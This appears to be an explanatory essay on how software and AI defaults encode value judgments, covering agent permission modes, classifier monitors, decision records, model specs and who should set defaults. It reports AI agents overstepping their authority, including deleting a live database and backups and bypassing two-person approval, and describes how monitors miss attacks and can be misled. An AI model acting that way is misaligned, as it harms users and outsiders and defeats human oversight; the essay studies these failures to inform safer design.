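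In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It also warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Five months later, on August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, including Pro, Max and Team. It remained optional at first for large organizations on the Enterprise plan and for customers who reach Claude through programming interfaces or cloud services, though Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. Users who had chosen another default might get a one-time prompt asking if they wanted to change. This was much milder than the banks' campaign against the overdraft default, but Anthropic still had an interest in what users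 chose.

Anthropic's main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Using both reviewers would have caught only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

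Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

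On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. However, its published data cover only Claude Code. A classifier that recognizes a dangerous shell command may be worse at recognizing an email the user would not have wanted to send.

### How well the argument holds up

The error rates are easier to understand as numbers of actions. Suppose again that an agent takes 10,000 actions that need review, and 10 of them are dangerous.

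| Who reviews the actions | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A person as attentive as the testers | 8.6 | Not measured |
| The classifier, with the miss rate from the tester study | 1.1 | About 40 |
| The classifier, with the miss rate from March | 1.7 | About 40 |

The figures of 8.6 and 1.1 come from staged commands, while the 40 false alarms come from Anthropic employees' real work in March, and the company has since changed the classifier. Even so, the table shows that a person would have to stop about nine of the ten dangerous actions, session after session, to match the classifier's result in the tester study.

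Some people may manage that, and the experiment is weak evidence about them. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A developer who sees a command aimed at the company's customer database has much more reason to stop and read. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. The study shows that people can approve obviously dangerous commands at a very high rate, but it doesn't measure how often experts do so on their own systems.

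The flagged sessions come from real work, but users chose their own permission mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of sessions in the two modes. If they flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, a smaller share of the flagged sessions would involve serious harm even if auto mode were no safer.

Outside tests are weaker evidence of the classifier's effectiveness than they seem. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in material they would read. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's models with no permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 percent of artificial attacks before Anthropic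 strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. The miss rate was far higher in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic also gains from longer runs. It reports that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 working for hours, and that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 percent more code changes. This doesn't make the safety data wrong, but an agent that runs longer takes more actions, so more dangerous ones can get through even at a lower error rate. At the rates from the tester study, auto mode would let through more dangerous actions than manual approval if it led someone to delegate eight times as many actions. The user would get more finished work, but someone else might suffer the damage.

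*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 695 incidents, describes one such case. An agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed another customer, who had never used the agent, from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions counted only harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, so it would leave out an action that the user asked for but that hurt someone else.

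The classifier has rules that protect other people, such as blocking changes to shared resources, and it probably enforces them more reliably than a tired user. That makes auto mode a better default than manual approval for users who no longer read prompts. The case for auto mode is much weaker for users who still read them, or who work on systems that many people depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

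### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had given similar reasons when it released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent approval prompts make users less safe because some switch to full access, some write rules that are too broad, and some approve commands they don't understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything through a Python script. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another session without a sandbox or approvals.

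Auto-review works together with the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent had gone too far, close to the rate for Anthropic's classifier in the tester study. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but not that its approvals were right, since OpenAI itself argues that users approve things they don't understand.

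Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer, and that it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. An agent could therefore ruin a project's files without triggering a review, but the sandbox limits the damage a missed command can do. In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to users unless they turned on Auto-review. For people who don't read prompts, a sandbox with automatic review of exceptions looks safer than either company's default, because one faulty judgment is less likely to expose everything on the computer.

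Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to maintain, since each new task may need access to another folder or website. This is a valid objection, and users who find a sandbox too restrictive may turn it off. A provider could reduce the work by supplying ready-made limits for common tasks. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles: read-only, editing within the project, and full access.

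### Do agents know when to ask?

Reviewers would matter less if agents stopped to ask at the right moments. In October, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026). In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but also publishes some of the user's sensitive code in a reply.

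Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the model, how much it reasoned and the software that connected it to its tools. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent of the time when they encountered planted malicious instructions, so defenses against attackers will miss much of the problem. The tasks re-create situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so everyday rates are probably lower.

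Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. The simulated user also refused every request to exceed the task, and a real user who approves 97 percent of prompts would offer much less protection.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how models decide whether to ask before acting. Ten models judged short scenarios, such as whether an agent told to clean up a downloads folder may move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. When the same decisions appeared in five equivalent formats, the share in which a model chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.8, varied by only 4.2 points. A deployer who shortens an agent's instructions could therefore change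 how often it acts without asking, and should test for this.

Models also asked for permission less often when they did a task themselves than when they judged an action somebody else had proposed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2 percent of tasks. The two situations differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's answers about when it would ask are a poor guide to what it will do.

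Models took an action less often when it was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. But when Pochampally gave three models a written rule that settled the matter, they made the right decision at least 97 percent of the time. The scenarios were short and artificial, but the result suggests that deployers should write down when an agent must ask, especially for actions that affect other people.

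Users seem to mind agents acting without asking more than they mind needless questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 agent failures from Reddit posts. In 4.2 percent of them, the agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.2 percent it asked needlessly. But people are more likely to post about a lost file than an annoying prompt, so these percentages don't show how often either happens.

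### When the agent can reach too much

A written rule can't stop an agent that ignores it or doesn't realize what a command will do. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with every backup on the same storage, in about nine seconds. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that someone had issued for managing web addresses but that also allowed it to delete live data.

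Nobody could have read a warning and intervened in nine seconds. An approval prompt before the deletion might have helped, but data from the tester study suggest it might not have. It would have been more dependable to limit the agent's access, either with a token that could only manage web addresses or with backups that the agent's token couldn't delete. Either limit could have prevented the permanent loss, even if the agent had completely misunderstood the task.

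An agent can also inherit too much authority from the person who starts it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received the access rights of the engineer who had assigned it to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but those rights let the agent bypass this. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent should have its own account with only the rights its task requires.

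Companies also have to check that their limits are in force, because a "network off" setting may not match what the system does. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that they had mistakenly connected some test systems to the internet, and they changed their network-access defaults afterwards. Codex includes a command that runs a program inside the sandbox, so a team can confirm that the program can't open an outside website before giving an agent any work.

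### Setting the default by reversibility, reach and who is affected

Whether an agent may take an action without asking should depend on whether someone can undo the action, how far its effects reach, and whether it affects people who haven't agreed to the risk. If these factors conflict, the most worrying one should decide the default.

| Action | Can the school undo it? | How far does it reach? | Who is affected? | Default |
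|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a newsletter | Yes | One file | The office | Go ahead |
| Move old drafts to the trash | Yes, for 30 days | One folder | The office | Go ahead and report it |
| Change a room booking | Usually | The school calendar | Other staff | Automatic review |
| Email 400 parents | No | Outside the school | Families | The school secretary approves |
| Delete pupils' records | Only from a separate backup | The whole school | Pupils | The agent has no access |

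If the secretary can check the email in a minute, and a mistake would take up ten hours of staff and parents' time in total, it is worth asking before sending it when the chance of an error is above about 1 in 600, as long as the secretary would notice the error. A room booking is easier to correct, so automatic review is enough, even if it sometimes misses a mistake.

The same action can need different defaults in different places. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in a folder with version control, where the user can usually restore an earlier version, and giving it read-only access in a folder without it. The school could likewise let the agent do more without asking once the school has a backup that the agent can't change or delete and has tested restoring the records from it.

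Users can accept risks to their own files, but not on behalf of others, such as parents or customers. The strictest limits should therefore protect outsiders, and users shouldn't be able to remove those limits with one click. Claude Code's auto mode has a few such rules. For example, it is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

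With these defaults, the secretary might see five prompts a week instead of hundreds. That should help, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so the wording of the prompts matters too. "Send this message to 400 parents? You can't recall it" is easier to judge than a line of code. The school can also run a small version of the testers' experiment by occasionally showing the secretary a harmless fake prompt with an obvious mistake, such as a message about one pupil's medical condition addressed to every family. If the secretary approves it, the school needs another safeguard before the agent sends any real messages.

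## How to document a setting

Suppose the school secretary leaves. The next secretary can see that the agent needs approval before it emails parents, but not that someone weighed a minute of checking against ten hours of clearing up a mistake. Without knowing this, the new secretary may loosen the setting just because the prompts are annoying. A *decision record* is a short written account of a setting's value, the alternatives, the people it affects, who approved it and when it will next be reviewed. A team needs one for each setting that ranked high in its search for value judgments.

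A useful record has eight fields:

1. The setting, its current value and the date it took effect.
2. The alternatives the team tested. If there are none, nobody can tell whether the team made a choice.
3. Who gains and who loses at each value, in numbers of people where possible.
4. The evidence for those numbers, including how much there is and how old it is.
5. The exchange rate between errors, meaning how much of one harm the organization accepts in order to avoid another.
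6. Any dissent, in the dissenter's own words.
7. The approver, who should be a named person with the power to change the value.
8. The date or event that triggers a review.

A team can easily leave out the exchange rate, because it can pick a number without working out the exchange rate that number implies. The US guidance on preventing breast cancer, for example, gave a threshold but no exchange rate.

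### A worked example: refunds of up to $50

A hypothetical online shop has an AI customer-service agent that may refund up to $50 without asking staff. Larger requests wait about three days for a member of staff, whose time costs $2 per request. The shop gets 10,000 requests a month, of which 9,800 are honest and 200 are false claims that the agent would pay but staff would refuse.

| Limit | Honest customers who wait | False refunds | Staff time | Total cost to the shop |
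|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5,800 | $600 | $11,920 | $12,520 |
| $50 | 2,800 | $3,000 | $5,800 | $8,800 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $9,400 | $2,040 | $11,440 |

A $50 limit is better than a $20 limit for both the shop and its honest customers. Raising it to $100 would cost the shop another $2,640 a month and spare 1,800 people the wait, which is about $1.47 each. By staying at $50, the shop implies that making an honest customer wait three days does less than $1.47 worth of harm. The completed record might look like this:

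| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and value | Largest refund the agent may pay without asking: $50, from June 1 |
| Alternatives tested | $20 and $100 |
| Who gains and loses | At $20, 3,000 more honest customers wait. At $100, 1,800 fewer wait, but the shop pays $6,400 more in false claims. At $50, 45 percent of honest rural customers wait, compared with 29 percent overall, because they combine orders to save on delivery |
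| Evidence | Staff checked a random 1,000 requests from April |
| Exchange rate | Sparing one honest customer a three-day wait is worth less than $1.47 |
| Dissent | Customer service manager: "Some people need that $80 for groceries." Fraud manager: "Keep it at $20 until we can block repeat claims." |
| Approver | The head of operations, by name |
| Review | December 1, or sooner if claims between $45 and $50 double |

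The $1.47 figure is less certain than it looks, because the sample of 1,000 requests contained only eight false claims between $50 and $100. If the true rate is half as high, a $100 limit would save the shop money and spare customers the wait. If it is twice as high, the cost per customer would rise to almost $5. The shop should therefore check more requests of that size before the review.

Whoever fills in this record may also notice two other settings that need their own records. The limit applies to each refund, so someone could claim $49 every week unless the shop also sets a limit per customer. The shop also has to decide whether the agent may refuse a refund without asking. If the agent can refuse any request but pay only small ones, most of the large mistakes it makes unsupervised will be at the customers' expense.

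### IEEE 7000: starting from values

The refund record starts with a setting that already exists. IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, starts while a system is still at the design stage. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the process, which has roughly seven steps:

1. The team describes what the system will do, which outside companies it depends on and whom it affects, including people who will never use it.
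2. The team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each based on a moral theory. Which values would gain or suffer if many people used the system (utilitarianism)? How would it affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which of the team's own principles does it affect that they think society must preserve (duty ethics)? A fourth question can come from the local culture's own ethical tradition.
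3. The team groups the answers into *core values*, such as privacy, and the *value qualities* that support or undermine them, such as informed consent. It then adds any qualities that the law or philosophy recognizes but the stakeholders didn't mention.
4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. They consider seven criteria, such as whether the system uses people merely as a means and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the order.
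5. The team turns each pair of core value and quality into an *ethical value requirement*, which should be precise enough to test.
6. For each requirement, the team either changes how the organization works or asks what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains.
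7. A *value register* links every value to its requirements and controls by number, so that someone can later trace why a feature exists and check whether it works.

At the online shop, the core value might be fairness, and the quality might be prompt repayment. The ethical value requirement could be that 95 percent of honest customers get their money within a day. Neither limit meets this requirement, because 29 percent of honest customers wait three days under the $50 limit and 10 percent do under the $100 limit. The shop would need more staff to meet it, which it might not have considered if it had only compared limits.

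IEEE 7000 deliberately avoids starting from a ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna examined a system for tracking older customers inside a clothing store. Those who had first read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group visited the store and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help. The ranking in step 4 also takes the law into account, so privacy might still come first.

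IEEE 7000 ranks core values and does not treat them as trade-offs, but a ranking can't determine a number. Even if the shop ranks prompt repayment above preventing fraud, it still has to choose between $50 and $100. A team that uses the standard therefore still needs to work out the exchange rate.

### What the process found and what it cost

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a trial involving a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would speak to patients by video and refer them to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The analysis identified 20 stakeholders, including older people without internet access and young doctors who hadn't yet earned good ratings. The young doctors had no part in the service but would lose patients because of how it ranked specialists. The start-up also depended on a cloud company to store health data.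 Most cloud services give customers little influence over how they run, so the start-up had to look for an unusually open one.

Students used the three questions to examine the start-up and listed 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. But the company had already settled its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. A team that wants to use IEEE 7000 should therefore start early.

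Even supporters of the process admit that it is expensive. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said it would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", but that they would definitely use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler say that applying it to an existing product takes heavy investment and often a different architecture. A company may also have to drop suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection, and find investors who accept goals other than profit.

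They say, in return, the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Spiekermann helped initiate the standard and was vice-chair of the group that wrote it, and the figure comes from their own team's case studies. Finding more potential harms also doesn't prove the finished product did less damage. The full process seems worthwhile for a new system that could seriously hurt people. For one doubtful threshold in an existing product, a decision record gives most of the benefit for much less work.

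### What model cards and system cards leave out

AI companies already publish several kinds of documents about their systems. The most common is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the card was meant to summarize a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. It describes the model, so it doesn't cover a refund limit that a shop adds later. A *system card* covers more of the finished product, including its safeguards and how they performed in tests.

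*Reward Reports*, which Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, are closer to decision records. They cover systems that keep learning after launch and state what the system optimizes, why its designers chose that goal, and what should trigger a revision. Facebook could have used one to record why it counted an angry reaction as five likes.

| Document | Subject | What it covers about settings |
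|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Conditions of the tests, but rarely a deployer's own values |
| System card | A model with its safeguards | Which safeguards exist and how they performed |
| Reward Report | A system that keeps learning | What it optimizes, why, and when to revise this |
| Decision record | One setting | Alternatives, who loses, exchange rate, dissent and approver |

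Companies often leave these documents incomplete. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90 percent described the model's architecture, but only about 65 percent mentioned safety tests and about 60 percent mentioned bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, which makes them hard to compare. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a document that could become a common standard.

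The Atlas also scores how complete a provider's documentation is. Refusals count for one point out of 100, and no item is specifically about default settings or thresholds, so a provider could get full marks without explaining any of its defaults.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers had changed many indicators and added new companies. The indicators cover system prompts, permitted and prohibited behaviors, and change logs, all of which help outsiders follow a model's defaults, but none is specifically about the threshold of a deployed filter.

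*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for details of 30 widely used AI agents, including settings such as which actions need approval and whether users can stop the agent. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Only four agents had their own system cards.

A case study of HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, shows why recording a default isn't enough. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when data changes, can act without approval in the background. If a company recorded only "approval required: yes", the entry would be accurate about the default but would mislead readers about how the company's agents behave. The record should therefore include known exceptions.

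### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave. The documents serve partly as decision records for the models' defaults.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's rules differ in who may change them:

| Kind of rule | Can deployers and users change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
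| Hard rule | No | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level default | Yes, but only by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | Yes, and the model may also infer a preference | Tone and style |

OpenAI requires an explicit instruction to change the second kind of default so that any request for a different stance on the facts is visible. The Spec also uses examples to make value judgments concrete. For instance, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. The example lets readers see exactly what the default is, even if they disagree with it.

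On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as a strong default. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't do so just because it thinks they want to hear it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most other rules also remain defaults that people can change.

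The Spec tells a model acting as an agent to control the side effects of its actions, for example by preferring reversible steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI moved this principle from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but notes that Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference because users could already do much the same. If it does make a difference, the people most at risk are outsiders, such as the parents on the school's mailing list, who have no say in what the user overrides. The changelog entry that Mowshowitz quotes records the move but not the reason for it.

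Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules than the Spec does. It explains its reasons at length and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Deployers can change many of Claude's defaults, and can widen or narrow what users may change. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, for example. Deployers cannot remove some protections, such as directing people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

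The constitution also comes close to stating how much worse a miss is than a wrongful refusal. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and says that some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do harm. Under the threshold rule, refusing at one in a million means treating a miss as about a million times as bad. But the constitution doesn't assign such numbers to particular topics.

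Both documents explain many defaults but are incomplete as decision records. At OpenAI, anyone can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves it, so no single named person is responsible for a given default. The Spec usually describes how OpenAI expects its models to behave up to three months ahead. OpenAI says its current models don't fully follow the Spec, and it publishes tests that measure the gap. A refund limit doesn't have this gap if ordinary software enforces it.

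The largest omission is the filters around the models. OpenAI says the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate. If a nurse's question about a fatal dose triggers a classifier, the nurse can't look up the threshold in either document, or how often the classifier blocks harmless questions like that one. Anthropic publishes some average rates for its classifiers elsewhere, but not the scores at which they block a request.

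*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) sets out to provide guidance for writers of such documents because almost none existed. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. The same criticism applies to decision records. The shop's record would be more useful with an example near the limit, such as a regular customer who asks for $51 and says the money is for rent.

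### Reasons not to keep records

**Teams can write records after the fact.** A team may pick a number first and then look for evidence that supports it. Developers can also leave out awkward points. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. A company can make it harder to write records late by storing each record next to its setting and blocking any change to one without the other. For old settings, the team should admit what it doesn't know. "Copied from the supplier's template; nobody tested alternatives" would have been an honest and useful entry for the benefit office's 14-day deadline.

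**People may not read the records.** This is a serious risk because companies seldom update model documentation when the model changes, as Mamirov and colleagues note. Writing a record may still help by making the team think. The digital rights group CDT (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies, and lists ethical reflection by developers among the possible benefits. But this benefit is mainly theoretical, so a company shouldn't rely on it. It is safer to keep each record to a page and have the software alert the approver when a review is due. At the shop, the approver would get a message as soon as claims between $45 and $50 doubled.

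**A record can be used against the company in court.** An entry that puts a price on harm to customers looks bad, and it may look worse when the harm is an injury. In an experiment that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Companies that carefully document their decisions could therefore be worse off than those that don't, unless the law requires all companies to keep records.

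Having no record is also risky. Investigators learned why Uber had delayed its car's braking and criticized the company for assessing the risk inadequately. Facebook's internal warning about emoji reactions became public along with the reply "It's possible." A record that compares real alternatives is easier to defend than that exchange. Lawyers should see a record before the approver signs it, but if they want to remove the number of people harmed, the company should reconsider the setting.

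**Records can help people evade a filter.** If the shop publishes its limit, dishonest customers will claim $49. A company can publish who is affected, how often each error happens and how to appeal, and share exact thresholds and known weaknesses only with staff and auditors. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers describe refusal topics and system prompts in reports that help the regulator assess risks, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

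Secrecy matters more for some settings than for others. Publishing a list of phrases that get past a weapons filter would be dangerous, but publishing the filter's false alarm rate would help honest users a lot and attackers very little. The shop's $50 limit is hardly a secret, because anyone can find it by making a few claims of different sizes. Capping each customer's automatic refunds would protect the shop better than hiding the limit.

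## Who should decide, and how changes are approved and checked

A decision record names an approver, but it can't show whether that person should have made the decision. Uber limited how quickly its test car could increase its braking, and the people who might walk in front of the car had no say. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for different approaches to such choices: users could decide for themselves, one setting could be required for everyone, providers could choose by stated criteria, or regulators could make the final decision.

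Uber's jerk limit is a good test of these proposals because it trades passengers' comfort against pedestrians' safety. If the car in the Tempe crash had braked immediately, the higher limit Uber later adopted would have cut the estimated risk of death from about 30 percent to 10 percent.

### Leaving the choice to users

One group of philosophers proposed spotting value judgments by imagining two engineers who disagree about harm. They think the user should choose the settings that involve such judgments. Their example is software that estimates the volume of blood in a heart from a scan. It counts every pixel lighter than a threshold as blood, so a higher threshold gives a smaller volume, which can change the diagnosis in a borderline case. The scan is too noisy to show which threshold is correct.

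A doctor with a seriously ill patient will usually prefer a false alarm to a miss, while a scientist collecting statistics may prefer the opposite. The engineer can't know which of them will use the software, especially if another company later builds the component into a different product. The philosophers therefore want users to state which error they would rather avoid. If that is impractical, the engineer's assumption should at least be easy to find.

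This suits the doctor and the scientist, but a miss harms the patient, who doesn't use the software. Many users will also never change the setting, as the router surveys showed, unless the software makes them choose before they start.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical knob that lets a passenger set the weight a self-driving car gives to the passenger's life relative to other people's. If a crash is unavoidable, the car multiplies the weight of each person's life by that person's probability of death and picks the option with the lower result.

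Suppose the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Multiplying each weight by the chance of death gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If driving on had only a 70 percent chance of killing the pedestrian, its result would be 0.28 and the car would drive on. With equal weights, the car would swerve in both cases.

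The case for letting passengers set the knob is partly legal. The law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save their own life, but it is less likely to excuse a programmer who makes the same choice in advance and in safety. Contissa and colleagues think the excuse could cover a passenger who sets the knob, though the passenger might still owe compensation and pay more for insurance. They also expect manufacturers to favor passengers, because passengers are their customers. If the law required impartial cars, many people might refuse to use them.

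User choice works badly for the jerk limit. An owner who gets carsick would probably choose a low limit without realizing that it makes the car more dangerous to pedestrians. The pedestrians couldn't object, because they wouldn't know how the owner had set the limit.

### Binding everyone to the same setting

According to Contissa and colleagues, Gogoll and Müller want one mandatory ethics setting for all cars. They argue that individual choice leads to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

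A hypothetical city of a million people shows how this happens. They are all equally likely to be passengers or pedestrians in a crash. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. A selfish car saves the passenger, and an impartial one saves the pedestrians. The table gives one person's yearly risk of dying in one of these crashes.

| This person's car | If all other cars are impartial | If all other cars are selfish |
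|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 10 in a million | 30 in a million |
| Selfish | 0 | 20 in a million |

A selfish setting lowers a car owner's risk of death by 10 in a million, whatever settings other owners choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 20 in a million, compared with 10 in a million if all cars used an impartial setting. A rule requiring the impartial setting would therefore halve deaths.

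If some people hardly ever walk, the rule isn't in everyone's interest, because those people gain from cars programmed to favor their passengers and rarely face the danger such cars pose to pedestrians. The rule would still save lives overall, but its supporters would have to defend it as fair to pedestrians rather than as good for everyone.

A shared jerk limit for emergencies would also stop owners from putting other people at risk for a more comfortable ride, but someone would still have to choose the limit. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. But a manufacturer that leaves them out still has to decide how quickly the brakes come on.

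### Letting the provider choose by stated criteria

Rajiv Shah, who had surveyed home routers, worked with the law professor Jay Kesan on how to choose software defaults. The framework in Kesan and Shah's *Setting Software Defaults* (2006) has four main parts:

1. Decide whether people should be able to change the setting at all, or whether to build in a fixed value.
2. If they can change it, start from the value that users would want if they understood the setting.
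3. Choose a different value if users know much less than the provider. A default that works against the better-informed side gives that side a reason to explain the alternative.
4. Choose a different value if the setting harms outsiders, because what users want may not take that harm into account.

Under the third part, a company that wants to train its models on users' conversations would have to leave that setting off by default and persuade people to turn it on. The weakness of this approach is that a company can persuade people by confusing them, as the overdraft campaign showed.

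Most passengers would probably want a low jerk limit, but the fourth part supports a higher one because a low limit endangers pedestrians. The criteria therefore lead to a sensible result, as long as the provider is willing to make its own customers less comfortable.

Providers aren't always willing to act against their own interests. *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features?* (Mirza, Giardini and Buza, 2025) describes Meta's Project Daisy, which made the number of likes on posts less visible. In tests, the change benefited teenagers but reduced revenue and engagement. Meta released the feature switched off by default and promoted it as a matter of user choice.

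A provider with good intentions may also lack expertise. Apple released its AirPort Extreme, a wireless base station, without knowing that experts favored having the firewall on by default. After a public controversy, Apple asked the IETF, an internet standards body, to clarify its position.

### Giving regulators the final word

The case for regulators is strongest when a setting harms people who are neither users nor customers. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) observe that engineers in private companies make many of the detailed choices in AI design. Mulligan and Bamberger don't want companies to end up making policy decisions this way, and they warn that companies' own risk procedures can look legitimate while doing little for the public.

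Mulligan and Bamberger favor agencies that already understand a field over one new AI regulator. The agencies would hire technical staff and involve affected people throughout a system's development and use. Mulligan and Bamberger also recommend designs that keep values adjustable where possible.

The examples come from the Biden administration, and they also show how fragile this approach is. Some rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked less than 15 months after Biden signed it. An agency can also overlook a setting. For example, the US rule on automatic emergency braking does not address jerk, which is how quickly a car's acceleration or deceleration changes.

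Regulators, providers and owners should each decide part of how the jerk limit works. A regulator could require cars to reach full braking within a certain time in an emergency, and let providers choose a shorter time. Owners could choose how gently the car slows for an ordinary red light, since that mostly affects their own comfort. More generally, users should control settings whose harm falls on themselves, and regulators should set minimum protections for everyone else.

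### How hard a default should be to change

Once it is decided who may change a default, someone must still decide how easy the change should be. The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term *altering rules* for the conditions for replacing a default. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), he argues that lawmakers who write these rules should consider the burden of making a change, the consequences of mistakes, and the harm to others.

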